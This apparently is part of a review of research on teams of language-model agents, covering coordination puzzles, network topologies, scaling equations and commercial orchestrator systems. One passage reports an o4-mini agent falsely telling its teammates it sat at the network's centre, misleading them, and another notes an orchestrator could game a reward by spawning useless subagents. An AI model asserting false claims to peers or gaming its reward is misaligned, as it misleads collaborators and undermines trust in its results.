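| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 | 55 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 53 | 47 | 43 | 98 | 99 | 68 |
| o4-mini | 22 | 33 | 27 | 92 | 92 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32 | 36 | 16 | 69 | 85 | 48 |
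| GPT-4.1 mini | 5 | 12 | 22 | 86 | 99 | 45 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20 | 20 | 7 | 56 | 85 | 38 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 21 | 30 | 13 | 38 | 67 | 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14 | 18 | 8 | 19 | 69 | 26 |

Nearly every model did best on the two puzzles that in theory need the most rounds. Distance between agents was therefore not the main obstacle in these small networks.

GPT-4.1 mini solved 99% of the consensus puzzles but only 5% of the colouring puzzles. Copies of one model tend to reason alike, which helps when they need to give the same answer and hurts when they need to give different ones. The model's partial scores on colouring support this explanation, since only 58% of neighbouring pairs ended up in different groups, while random choices would separate at least 67% in any of these networks. In leader election, Llama 4 Scout did about as well as guessing, which would succeed about 40% of the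 time at these sizes, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did considerably worse.

Success generally fell as networks grew from 4 to 16 agents. To test larger networks, Grötschla and colleagues ran Gemini 2.0 Flash on 81 networks of 20 to 100 agents, with 2D + 1 rounds for every puzzle. Its success rate fell smoothly as the number of agents increased, to near zero on all five puzzles at 100 agents.

Strict scoring can produce such a fall even if individual agents don't get worse. Suppose each neighbouring pair has a 99% chance of being in different groups, independently of the others. A Delaunay network of 16 agents has about 40 such pairs, and one of 100 agents has about 285. The chance of a perfect colouring is then 0.99⁴⁰ (67%) in the small network and 0.99²⁸⁵ (6%) in the large one. A developer who had measured the error rate per pair in small networks could have predicted that drop. The published partial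 scores don't include the large networks, so it isn't clear how much of the actual fall is due to strict scoring.

### One model on six kinds of network

Orogat and colleagues used the same puzzles in MAFBench, their test suite for agent systems. They kept the model and prompts fixed and varied the network, testing 4, 8, 16, 50 and 100 agents on the three AgentsNet network families plus a chain, a hierarchy and a fully connected network. Local puzzles on networks of up to 16 agents ran for at least eight rounds. Global puzzles, and all puzzles on larger networks, ran for 2D + 1 rounds, where D is the network's diameter.

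The table gives the results for 100 agents. The token counts are for the consensus puzzle.

| Network | Rounds | Tokens (millions) | Colouring | Matching | Vertex cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | 15 | 10.7 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Scale-free | 11 | 5.7 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Delaunay | 19 | 18.3 | 0.81 | 0.0 | 0.80 |
| Hierarchy | 15 | 8.3 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Fully connected | 3 | 2.6 | not tested | 0.42 | not tested |
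| Chain | over 40 | excluded | excluded | excluded | excluded |

Only the fully connected network reached consensus consistently, and it did so in three rounds even with 100 agents. Parts of the small-world and scale-free networks agreed, but at large sizes stable boundaries separated clusters that had chosen different values. Agents in the Delaunay networks split into small neighbourhoods that still disagreed when the rounds ran out.

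Agents that always answered 0 would have succeeded in every network, so a lack of information cannot explain why the sparse networks failed. Perhaps agents adopted different values from different neighbours and then had trouble abandoning them.

An earlier version of the paper calls the fully connected network a star. But the table reports three rounds, which fits only a fully connected network, since a star needs five by the 2D + 1 rule. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a star, which would need far fewer messages, would have performed.

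### High scores for unsolved puzzles

The colouring scores of 0.97 and 0.98 probably measure something different from the near-zero success that Grötschla and colleagues found at 100 agents. Orogat and colleagues ran each configuration once, and a single run would score 0 or 1 if only complete solutions counted. The published values must therefore be partial scores, presumably the share of neighbouring pairs in different groups. Every local puzzle in the table would be a failure if only complete solutions counted.

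Random choices also get high partial scores in colouring. With Δ + 1 groups, where Δ is the largest number of neighbours any agent has, two neighbours choosing at random pick different groups with probability Δ/(Δ + 1). On a scale-free network whose biggest hub has 20 neighbours, random choices would score 0.95 on average, close to the measured 0.97. In a Delaunay network of 100 agents, at least one agent will normally have six or more neighbours, so random choices should score at least 0.86, which is higher than the measured 0.81.

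The matching score of 0.0 for the Delaunay network is probably an error. It would mean that none of the 100 agents made a consistent choice. The table also lists the same token count (18.283 million) and running time (1,400 seconds) for the matching and consensus runs on this network, which suggests that someone copied one result over the other.

The single runs are also noisy. In the chain, the matching score was 1.0 with four agents, 0.5 with eight and 1.0 with 16, so differences of a few hundredths between topologies mean very little.

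### The chains that never ran

Orogat and colleagues excluded runs that would take more than 40 rounds. Under the 2D + 1 rule, a chain of n agents needs 2n − 1 rounds, so the limit excludes every chain longer than 20 agents. Chains of 50 and 100 agents would have needed 99 and 199 rounds. We therefore don't know from this study whether these long chains would have solved the puzzles.

For the local puzzles, the exclusion wasn't necessary. A chain of 16 agents scored 0.93 on colouring after eight rounds. Agents in a longer chain have the same number of neighbours, and a valid colouring doesn't require messages to travel from end to end, so a similar number of rounds might have been enough for a longer chain too.

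Token use in the shorter chains shows why a limit was attractive. A chain of 16 agents used 5.2 million tokens over 31 rounds of the consensus puzzle, twice as many as the fully connected network of 100. Tokens per agent per round rose from about 2,700 in a chain of 4 to 5,400 in a chain of 8 and 10,400 in a chain of 16, as expected if agents reread a growing history.

### Too few rounds, too much to read, or a poor strategy

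A team can fail because there are too few rounds for messages to cross the network, because agents have too much to read, or because the model chooses a poor strategy or carries it out badly. The results of the two studies can distinguish these causes in some cases.

Orogat and colleagues allowed 2D + 1 rounds for their global puzzles, so distance alone doesn't explain any of the failures. The program that passes on the earliest name elects a leader in D rounds. But language-model agents also have to agree on a method. If one agent's proposal takes D rounds to cross the network and the method takes another D, only one round is left to correct mistakes. Grötschla and colleagues found teams that settled on a strategy too late to carry it out. More rounds might have helped in such cases, even though messages had time to cross the network.

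Testing this would require varying the number of rounds on the same network, which neither study reports doing. Orogat and colleagues conclude that more interaction can't make up for a bad topology, but in their main tests on large networks, the diameter fixed the number of rounds. Their leader-election results hint at the opposite. Agents on the small-world and scale-free networks ended with several rival leaders, while those on the larger Delaunay networks, which had more rounds, eventually settled on one. The networks also differ in other ways, so the extra rounds may not explain the result.

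Other experiments suggest that agreement can take much longer than the distance limit. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) gave groups of Llama-3.1-70B agents up to 10,000 rounds to settle on one of two options. With 100 agents, the average time to consensus ranged from about 38 to about 955 rounds, depending on the pair of options and how many neighbours each agent had. These rounds aren't directly comparable with AgentsNet's, because the agents in the 2026 study don't all exchange messages at once.

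However, more time doesn't always produce agreement. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran 432 naming games on eight networks of 16 agents. In these games, agents try to use the same name as their neighbours. In centralised networks, agents with longer memories settled faster, but into groups with different names. Agents that bridged separate parts of a network also coordinated less successfully. Once a team has split into such groups, more rounds of the same game are unlikely to help.

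A heavy reading load slows agents down but doesn't prevent them from agreeing on a simple choice. Agents in the fully connected network of 100 had up to 99 neighbours' messages to read in each round and still reached consensus. A round of consensus took about 307 seconds in that network, compared with 67 seconds in the scale-free one.

The load also grew more slowly than the number of channels. From 16 agents to 100, the channel count grew 41-fold, while the tokens used in leader election grew only 14-fold. Agents must have written shorter messages or skipped some neighbours, which the rules allow.

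Matching scored poorly in the large fully connected networks, at 0.24 with 50 agents and 0.42 with 100. Reading load is a possible cause, but each agent also had dozens of potential partners, and the rule for larger networks set matching at three rounds instead of the eight used in smaller ones. The results can't show which of these changes mattered.

Poor strategy is easiest to identify in small networks. In one vertex-cover puzzle, four o4-mini agents were all connected to each other, so any three of them were a valid set of coordinators. Three of the agents had worked this out and agreed on a plan. In the last round, the fourth agent, Jeremy, told the others that the network was a star with himself at the centre, contradicting the messages he had just received. Two of them believed him and stepped down. The third rejected his claim, but the original plan hadn't made her a coordinator.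 This left Jeremy as the only coordinator and three channels uncovered. The agents had received all the information they needed, and each had only three neighbours, so neither distance nor reading load can explain the failure.

Stronger models make such mistakes too. In a matching puzzle with eight Gemini 2.5 Pro agents, two neighbours told each other in the second round that they each expected to pair with a different agent. Neither of those pairings happened, but the two neighbours didn't contact each other again, and both ended up unpaired.

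Differences between models on the same networks also suggest that ability is a cause. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved every leader election and Claude 3.5 Haiku solved 19%, although both had the same number of rounds and the same neighbours. A weaker model may both plan badly and have trouble with long conversations, so this comparison can't separate the two.

Neither study reports a 100-agent result for a named 2026 frontier model. Grötschla and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was well behind the leaders even in small networks, and Orogat and colleagues don't name the model in their topology tests. If errors were independent, even a better model would have to give different colours to about 99.8% of neighbouring pairs to solve half the colouring puzzles on a 100-agent Delaunay network. The best models in the 2025 tests did so for 96% of pairs, in networks of at most 16 agents.

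## Tool-using teams under a fixed budget

The agents in those puzzles could only send messages. Many practical tasks also require tools, and one agent's action can change what the others should do next. Kim and colleagues studied tool-using teams in 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and a way of organising the agents. They dispute the idea, reflected in MacNet's logistic curve, that performance grows reliably with the number of agents, and they fitted an equation to help developers predict which design suits a task.

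The paper's first version, from December 2025, covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks. A later revision added two benchmarks and changed several conclusions. The May 2026 code release, *ybkim95/agent-scaling* (2026), accompanies a "submitted manuscript", so the paper was probably still under review then.

### One agent and four kinds of team

The study compares five designs:

- **Single agent.** One agent works alone for up to ten steps.
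- **Independent.** Three agents work in parallel without exchanging messages. A final step joins their outputs together, with no comparison or vote.
- **Centralised.** An orchestrator directs three workers for up to five rounds, and each worker can take three steps per round. This is a star.
- **Decentralised.** Three agents debate for three rounds, with three steps each per round. This is a mesh.
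- **Hybrid.** This is the centralised design with some direct messages between workers.

The independent team is weaker than the voting teams described earlier because two of its agents with the right answer can't outvote a third that is wrong.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic worked on the original four benchmarks. For the two added later, Kim and colleagues count eight, because Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Sonnet 3.7. The table shows the average score of the single agent and the relative change under the worst and best team designs. (The averages in the last two rows come from the published scores, which also include Gemini 3 Flash.)

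| Benchmark | Tasks | Number of tasks | Single agent | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 50 | 34.9% | Independent, +57% | Centralised, +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Research across web pages | 100 | 31.8% | Independent, −35% | Decentralised, +9.2% |
| WorkBench | Email, calendars and other office work | 100 | 62.9% | Independent, −11% | Decentralised, +5.6% |
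| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 100 | 56.8% | Independent, −70.0% | Hybrid, −39.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing issues in real software | 20 | 52.2% | Independent, −15% | Hybrid, −2% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 20 | 34.4% | Centralised, −19% | Independent, +2% |

### A gain in finance and a loss in Minecraft

The centralised team raised the average score on Finance Agent from 34.9% to 63.1%, while the independent team lowered the average score on PlanCraft from 56.8% to 17.0%. Differences this large, averaged over nine models, are very unlikely to be noise.

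The finance questions divide easily into parts. In one trace, a single agent searched for news of a merger, then searched company filings, and spent its remaining turns following one lead after another without covering enough of the question. A centralised team could research several parts at once. In their January 2026 summary, Kim and colleagues give the example of one agent analysing revenue while others look at costs and competitors.

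Crafting is different because each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six pieces of diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall in three turns. The centralised team gave the recipe to one worker, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third worker's task was necessary, because the recipe search is instant and every agent can already see the inventory. The team spent part of its budget on messages about the other two tasks.

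This trace doesn't explain the 70.0% loss, though, because the independent team has no orchestrator to divide the task badly. A likelier cause is that its three agents stopped too early, so the task was still unfinished when their work was joined together. Independent teams took 11.4 turns on average, or fewer than four per agent, while a single agent took 7.2.

Kim and colleagues also give each benchmark a complexity score between 0 and 1, and say that teams help below about 0.40. Their results don't fit this rule. Finance Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419) have nearly the same score but opposite outcomes. Teams gained on BrowseComp-Plus, at 0.839, and lost on SWE-bench, at 0.255. The score also can't predict whether teams will help on a benchmark, because one of its three components is how much teams lost on that benchmark.

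### How equal the budgets were

The paper says that teams and single agents had the same total step limit, but its appendix lists limits of 10 steps for the single agent, 27 for the decentralised team and 45 for the centralised team's workers. Teams also used more steps in practice, as these averages calculated from the published figures show.

| Design | Agents | Turns | Tokens, relative to a single agent |
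|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 7.2 | 1 |
| Independent | 3 | 11.4 | 1.3 |
| Decentralised | 3 | 26.1 | 2.9 |
| Centralised | 4 | 27.7 | 3.1 |
| Hybrid | 4 | 44.3 | 4.8 |

Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, the losses on PlanCraft are strong evidence against teamwork, because the teams did worse than the single agent despite using more resources. The gain on Finance Agent can't be attributed to communication, because the single agent used only about a third as many tokens as the teams. Finance Agent's questions take an expert 15 to 30 minutes, so a limit of ten steps may also have held the single agent back.

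The independent team raised the finance score by about 20 points even though its agents exchanged no messages. With the centralised team's budget, the best team without communication should do at least as well, so coordination probably accounts for at most about 8 of the 28 points.

Extra messages can bring little benefit. The hybrid design took 60% more turns than the centralised design, and the difference in their success rates was not statistically significant.

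### A law for turns from three team sizes

Kim and colleagues fitted a power law to the number of turns, T, that a team of n agents takes:

T = 2.72 · (n + 0.5)^1.724

The law predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, and doubling a large team would multiply its turns by about 3.3. The paper concludes from this that when the total budget is fixed, each agent's reasoning gets sharply worse beyond three or four agents.

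The law is based on only three team sizes (one, three and four agents). Size also varies with design, since both four-agent teams have an orchestrator and neither three-agent team does. The formula gives 23.6 turns for three agents, but the two designs of that size took 11.4 and 26.1. It gives 36.4 for four agents, but those designs took 27.7 and 44.3. So the way agents work together can more than double the number of turns at the same team size.

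The researchers' limits also affect the turn counts, so a different limit on rounds would have produced a different law. The decentralised team averaged 26.1 turns, just below its maximum of 27. Under the same limits, ten debating agents could take at most 90 turns, well short of the predicted 157.

The published intervals don't include this uncertainty. The interval for ten agents, 143 to 172 turns, reflects only the uncertainty in the exponent. The first version predicted 13 to 20 turns for six agents, fewer than the centralised team of four took. The revision predicts 69 turns from the same average turn counts.

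### Teams of up to nine agents

A separate experiment tested 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 agents on two Google models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the weaker model, did best with seven agents and worse with nine. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralised teams did best with fewer than seven agents, and centralised teams improved little beyond five.

These results conflict with the supposed limit of three or four agents, but they are weak evidence for any particular best size. The paper presents them as a preliminary exploration, in a figure that doesn't name the benchmark. Four of the benchmarks have only 50 to 100 tasks, which would give each score a standard error of about five to seven points, so the peaks may be partly due to chance, like the peak in Li and colleagues' chains.

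The main configurations have at most four agents, so Kim and colleagues could have fitted an equation to them and used the scores at five, seven and nine agents as a held-out test. They report no such test. Their equation would also need values for overhead, redundancy and efficiency in the larger teams, and the main experiments measured these only for teams of three and four.

### What the equation adds

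The equation predicts a configuration's success rate from 19 terms. With the six most important for the paper's argument written out, it is

score = 0.430 + 0.126·I + 0.166·log(1 + T) + 0.040·log(1 + n) + 0.250·P₁ − 0.236·P₁·log(1 + n) − 0.096·E·T + 13 other terms

Here T is the number of tools (it stood for turns earlier), n is the number of agents, and P₁ is the single agent's score. I is the Intelligence Index, which combines a model's results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. E is efficiency, the success rate divided by the number of turns relative to a single agent. All the terms are in standard deviations from their averages, so raw values must be converted before they go into the formula.

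To test the equation, Kim and colleagues divided the configurations at random into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They repeated this with simpler equations.

| Terms included | Parameters | Cross-validated R² | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, tools and agents | 4 | 0.360 | −238.8 |
| Plus coordination measures | 10 | 0.363 | −243.2 |
| Plus single agent's score | 11 | 0.358 | −242.0 |
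| Plus interactions | 20 | 0.373 | −236.3 |

The 16 additional parameters raise R² by only 0.013. That is a tenth of the standard deviation of R² between the five groups (0.130) in a closely related version of the equation. AIC measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters, and lower values are better. The full equation has the worst AIC of the four, although the paper says it has the best.

The number of agents has no clear effect of its own. Its coefficient of 0.040 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Since teams had only three sizes and each size came with particular designs, the equation couldn't have isolated even a large effect of size.

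Much of the remaining error may come from measuring capability badly. GPT-5 nano has an Intelligence Index of 59 and Claude Sonnet 4 has 47, yet they scored 5% and 70% as single agents on SWE-bench. Replacing the index with each model's average single-agent score over the six benchmarks raises R² to 0.413. But that average includes some of the scores the equation is supposed to predict, and a developer would have to run the benchmarks to obtain it.

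The coefficient for efficiency and tools also seems to contradict the trade-off that Kim and colleagues infer from it, in which teams suffer most on tasks with many tools. The coefficient is negative, so efficient designs do relatively worse as the number of tools grows. Since the single agent is the most efficient design, the term taken alone implies that teams do relatively better on tool-heavy tasks. The scores don't clearly show the trade-off either. On WorkBench, which has 16 tools, the best team gained 5.6%, while on Terminal-Bench, which has two, the centralised team lost 19%.

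### The 45% threshold

The paper's main advice is that adding agents tends not to help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is the point at which the two agent-count terms written out above cancel:

0.040 − 0.236·P₁ = 0, so P₁ = 0.17

A value of 0.17 means a score 0.17 standard deviations above the single-agent average, which Kim and colleagues convert to about 45%. The calculation leaves out the other terms that change when a team replaces a single agent.

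Both coefficients are uncertain. If P₁ varies about as much as the six benchmark averages do, the confidence interval for the first coefficient alone would allow a threshold anywhere from roughly 40% to 53%. The second coefficient measures how much less agents help when the single agent is already good. Its p-value is 0.004 uncorrected, but 0.084 after a correction for testing 19 coefficients at once and 0.105 in a separate analysis that allows for similarities between configurations on the same benchmark.

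Kim and colleagues nevertheless call capability saturation their most robust finding, because the single agent's score is the only predictor that remains significant under both procedures. But that result is for the term 0.250·P₁, whose positive coefficient means that scores are higher where the single agent does well. It does not show whether adding agents helps less there.

The threshold has better support outside the regression. The first version proposed 45% based on four benchmarks, and the two later benchmarks tested it. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the best team beat the single agent when the single agent scored below the threshold and failed to beat it otherwise. The exception was GPT-5 on SWE-bench, where a single agent scored 65% and the decentralised team 70%.

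Comparing the single agent with the best of four teams makes it easy for the rule to succeed below the threshold. If all five designs were equally good, one of the four teams would usually beat the single agent by luck. When the single agent is compared with the average of the four teams instead, the rule holds in 13 of the 16 cases.

The losses above the threshold are more convincing, because luck should have favoured the teams there too. The best team failed to beat the single agent in six of seven cases, and the average team scored 15 points lower than the single agent. Some of this gap is a selection effect, since a single agent that was lucky on its 20 tasks is more likely to score above 45%. A high baseline also leaves teams less room to improve.

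The 45% threshold is therefore a reasonable warning against adding agents to a system that already works well. Adding agents to a system below the threshold won't necessarily improve it, and the threshold doesn't indicate how large a team should be.

### Choosing the best design

Kim and colleagues say that their equation picks the best of the five designs for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a model based on capability alone. This is compatible with an R² of 0.373, because R² measures how close the predicted scores are to the actual ones, and an equation can rank designs correctly even if all its predicted scores are ten points too high.

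The 87% comes from predictions on benchmarks that were also used to fit the equation. When one configuration is left out, most of the other designs on that benchmark remain in the fit, often with the same model. A developer with a new kind of task needs a harder test that leaves out a whole benchmark.

The first version reported an R² of 0.89 for that harder test. This was implausible, because the same version reported only 0.513 for predicting random configurations from familiar benchmarks, which should be easier. The revision withdraws the claim and says that leaving out a benchmark shows how hard success rates are to predict across different tasks, but it gives no score. Without one, the 87% can't support a claim about new kinds of task.

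The best design often can't be identified reliably, even within the known benchmarks. On SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, one task is worth five points. In 10 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the top two designs were tied or one task apart, so a second run could easily have produced a different winner.

Other results changed considerably when the two benchmarks were added.

| Result | First version, 4 benchmarks | Revision, 6 benchmarks |
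|---|---|---|
| Cross-validated R² | 0.513 | 0.373 |
| Single agent's score × agents | −0.408 | −0.236 |
| Efficiency × tools | −0.330 | −0.096 |
| Error amplification × tools | −0.097 | 0.022 (not significant) |
| Best design chosen correctly | 87% | 87% |
| R² with a whole benchmark left out | 0.89 | No score |

When more tasks were added, the main coefficients shrank by 42% to 71% and one changed sign, whereas a general law should change little. The 87% figure is the only result in the table that stayed the same, even though the equation behind it changed. The paper doesn't explain why.

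### Seventeen times the errors, or 1.2 times

In the study, independent teams amplify errors 17.2-fold, compared with 7.8-fold for decentralised teams, 5.1-fold for hybrid teams and 4.4-fold for centralised teams. In the January 2026 summary, Kim and colleagues describe error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, and present the centralised design as a way to make systems more reliable.

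The factor can't mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent. Averaged over the first four benchmarks, a single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.9 times as often. Independent teams failed on 63.0%, or 1.18 times as often.

The revision separates the two measures. The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which Kim and colleagues report as about 1.1 to 1.3. The trace-level factor, which produces the 17.2, uses the tokens in the agents' records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. It doesn't measure how often a team gives a wrong answer.

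The trace-level factor is also highest for independent teams, which is hard to explain because their agents don't coordinate and the paper's own classification of errors gives them a coordination failure rate of 0%. On a third measure, based on factual errors, independent teams make only 4.6% more errors than single agents, and the designs whose agents check each other's work make 22.7% fewer on average.

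The reduction in factual errors is the more useful result, since it fits the idea that an orchestrator or a peer can catch mistakes. But teams that made fewer factual errors didn't always complete more tasks. Averaged over the first four benchmarks, centralised teams succeeded on 46.3% of tasks and single agents on 46.6%.

### Newer models and mixed teams

Kim and colleagues also tested the equation on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which were not used to fit it. All three models have an Intelligence Index of 75, slightly above the highest value in the fit. The test used BrowseComp-Plus, one of the benchmarks used to fit the equation. The equation distinguishes models only by their index, so its predictions are the same for all three.

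| Design | Predicted | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52.1% | 45% | 36% | 34% |
| Independent | 41.3% | 35% | 40% | 36% |
| Centralised | 48.0% | 48% | 44% | 48% |
| Decentralised | 49.6% | 48% | 50% | 40% |
| Hybrid | 56.0% | 39% | 44% | 40% |

The equation's predictions were off by 7.7 points on average. Guessing any single score from 35% to 49% for every design and model would have given a smaller average error. The predictions for centralised teams were good, with two of the three exactly right, but those for hybrid teams were 12 to 17 points too high.

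The equation predicted that the hybrid design would be best for all three models and was wrong each time. It also ranked the single agent above the other three team designs, but with every model, at least one of those teams beat the single agent. Three models on one benchmark are a small test, but this is the situation where a developer would want to use the equation.

The 45% threshold was a better predictor than the equation. GPT-5.2, which scored 45% as a single agent, gained only 3 points from the best team, while the two Gemini models gained 14 points each. The equation did not predict this difference, but a developer could have anticipated it by running a single agent first.

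On the same benchmark, Kim and colleagues tested 13 teams that combined two models, to see whether mixing would get around the threshold. Centralised mixed teams scored on average 12.6 points below teams using only the stronger model, and decentralised ones scored 2.0 points above. The paper's first version reported that a weaker Claude orchestrator with stronger Claude workers scored 42%, against 32% for a team of the stronger model, a relative gain of 31%. The revision still reports 42% for the mixed team, but 43% for the comparison team.

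Centralised teams scored two to five points higher when the stronger model was used for the workers rather than the orchestrator. This held in all three model families, but each difference is within the margin of error for 100 tasks.

### Comparisons with other controls

In a 2026 comparison at equal thinking tokens, Tran and Kiela's single agent did better than their team on questions that require several facts. Answering those questions doesn't involve acting in an environment, so we can't infer from this result how a single agent and a team would compare on Finance Agent, where an agent has to find its evidence and several agents can search in parallel.

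Kim and colleagues' single GPT-5-mini agent solved 30% of the tasks in a small test on Terminal-Bench, and Sander and colleagues' single agent did about as well on the full benchmark. Kim and colleagues' centralised team solved 15%, or three tasks out of 20, whereas Sander and colleagues' team of five specialists scored about five points higher than their single agent. The teams differed in both roles and size, so neither result is enough to generalise about orchestrated teams.

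The two studies agree less well on GPT-5-nano. As a single agent, it solved about 10% of the full set but 25% of the first 20 tasks. The first 20 tasks may be easier, or the difference, about three tasks out of 20, could be chance. In a sample this small, a few tasks can move a model across the 45% threshold, so a developer applying the rule should measure the single agent on far more than 20 tasks.

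## Orchestrators with many workers in commercial systems

Kim and colleagues' main tests used teams of three or four agents. AI companies have since described much larger teams that work for hours or weeks, usually under an orchestrator.

A large team could be worth its cost if it gets more answers right, finishes sooner, or handles more material than fits in one agent's context. Published figures often mix these benefits, although a team can provide one without the others.

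In the accounts below, companies measured their own products. None of the accounts measures performance across a series of team sizes or compares a team with a single agent that used as many tokens. They show that large teams can do useful work, but not how performance changes as a team grows.

### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how its Claude model answers research questions. A lead agent plans the work and saves the plan outside its context, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then creates subagents and gives each one an objective, an output format, advice on sources and the limits of its task. The subagents search separately and send back their findings. The lead agent waits for all of them, then either creates more subagents or writes an answer, to which another agent adds citations.

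On Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Anthropic doesn't give the two scores. If the gain is relative and the maximum score is 100%, the single agent scored less than 53%, because otherwise the team's score would exceed 100%. One task was to find the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500. This task can be split into one search per company, and the single agent failed because it ran the searches slowly, one after another.

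In general use, Anthropic's single agents consume about four times as many tokens as a chat and its teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times the tokens of a single agent. Extra tokens might explain both the team's improvement and the similar gain of Kim and colleagues' centralised team in finance, without any benefit from teamwork.

Anthropic's own analysis also suggests that the team's main advantage is that it can make good use of more tokens than one agent can. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%. This correlation doesn't show that every extra token helps, and Anthropic also found that moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

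Anthropic instructs its lead agent to match the team size to the question. It should use one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls to find a simple fact, two to four subagents for a direct comparison, and more than ten for complex research. Early versions of the system sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question. Vague instructions also led subagents to duplicate work. In one case, one subagent researched the 2021 car-chip shortage while two others investigated the same 2025 supply chains. If the right number of agents depends this much on the question, a curve fitted to simple questions would poorly predict performance on complex ones.

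### Training an orchestrator to delegate

Anthropic shaped its lead agent's behaviour mainly through prompts. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, instead trained its orchestrator to divide work using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for good results (Kimi Team, *Kimi K2.5*, 2026). The subagents run on earlier versions of the model that stay fixed during training. Training only the orchestrator avoids having to decide which agents deserve credit for a right answer, which is difficult because a team can succeed even when some of its subagents make mistakes.

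The reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁·(creating subagents) + λ₂·(share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

Without the first part, the orchestrator tends to end up doing everything itself. With only the first part, it could earn rewards by creating subagents that do nothing useful, so the second part rewards finished subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so the reward eventually depends only on the quality of the result.

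Moonshot also limits how long a team may take, measured in what it calls critical steps. The count for each stage is the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start four subagents, which need 10, 12, 15 and 30 steps. The team does 68 steps of work but uses only 31 critical steps. Splitting the longest subtask into two halves of 15 steps would reduce the count to 16. Adding a fifth subagent with a short extra task would not change the count. The orchestrator therefore learns to divide the longest pieces of work. Because the limit applies to time rather than computation, a swarm can do far more work than a single agent with the same number of critical steps.

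Accuracy and the number of agents working in parallel both rose during training. That doesn't show that the added agents raised accuracy, because the orchestrator was also learning to use them better.

Kimi's launch page gives a maximum of 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps for K2.5. Kimi raised the limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for the next version, K2.6. These figures are upper limits, and the best team size for a given task may be much smaller.

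### Higher accuracy or more room to read

The K2.5 report compares a single agent with a swarm on three tests. One is WideSearch, in which agents collect many items of information from the web and lose points if they miss items or include wrong ones. Moonshot designed the third test, with tasks such as reading more than 100 documents or writing over 100,000 words.

| Test | Single agent | Swarm | Gain in points |
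|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 | 17.8 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 | 6.3 |
| In-house Swarm Bench | 41.6 | 58.3 | 16.7 |

The swarm's gain on BrowseComp shrinks from 17.8 points to 3.5 when the single agent uses context management, which frees space in the context as it fills up. In its main results, Moonshot reports 74.9% for K2.5 with context management, 14.3 points higher than without it. Most of the swarm's gain therefore seems to come from coping with a full context, which a single agent can also learn to do. Moonshot reports that the swarm was more accurate and needed far fewer critical steps than an agent that discarded its history, but the swarm may have used more tokens in total.

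Moonshot describes the swarm as a form of context management. Each subagent keeps its searches in its own context and returns only the relevant results. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives the example of an agent that reads a customer's full order history and passes the main agent a summary of 50 to 100 tokens. Anthropic lists this use separately from running agents in parallel. Subagents that took turns would keep the main agent's context just as short, but they wouldn't save any time.

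If each subagent reads 150,000 tokens and reports its findings in 1,000, a lead agent with ten subagents can draw on 1.5 million tokens by reading 10,000. With 200 subagents, the reports alone would fill a 200,000-token context. The hub of any large star topology can be overloaded in the same way. A bigger team would then need shorter reports or another layer of orchestrators.

The need for this extra room also depends on the model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with a context of one million tokens. According to Kimi, it scored 90.4% on BrowseComp without context management and 91.2% when it condensed its history at 300,000 tokens. Managing the context added 0.8 points, compared with 14.3 for K2.5, although K3 also started much closer to 100%. Both K3 scores are at least 12 points above the K2.5 swarm's. The announcement gives no swarm score for K3, so it is unclear whether a swarm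 would still help on this test. It does mention a job in which more than 20 subagents worked at once to analyse 391 gravitational-wave events.

### How much time parallel workers can save

The clearest benefit of the K2.5 swarm is that it saves time. On WideSearch, it reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. As the target score rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time grew from about 1.8 to over 7 units, a factor of about 4. The swarm's time grew from about 0.6 to 1.6 units, a factor of 2.7, although Moonshot calls it nearly constant.

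Some work can't be divided. An orchestrator has to plan before its workers can start, and it can't write a conclusion until they report back. If a share s of the job must be done in sequence and N workers divide the rest equally, the greatest possible speed-up is

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

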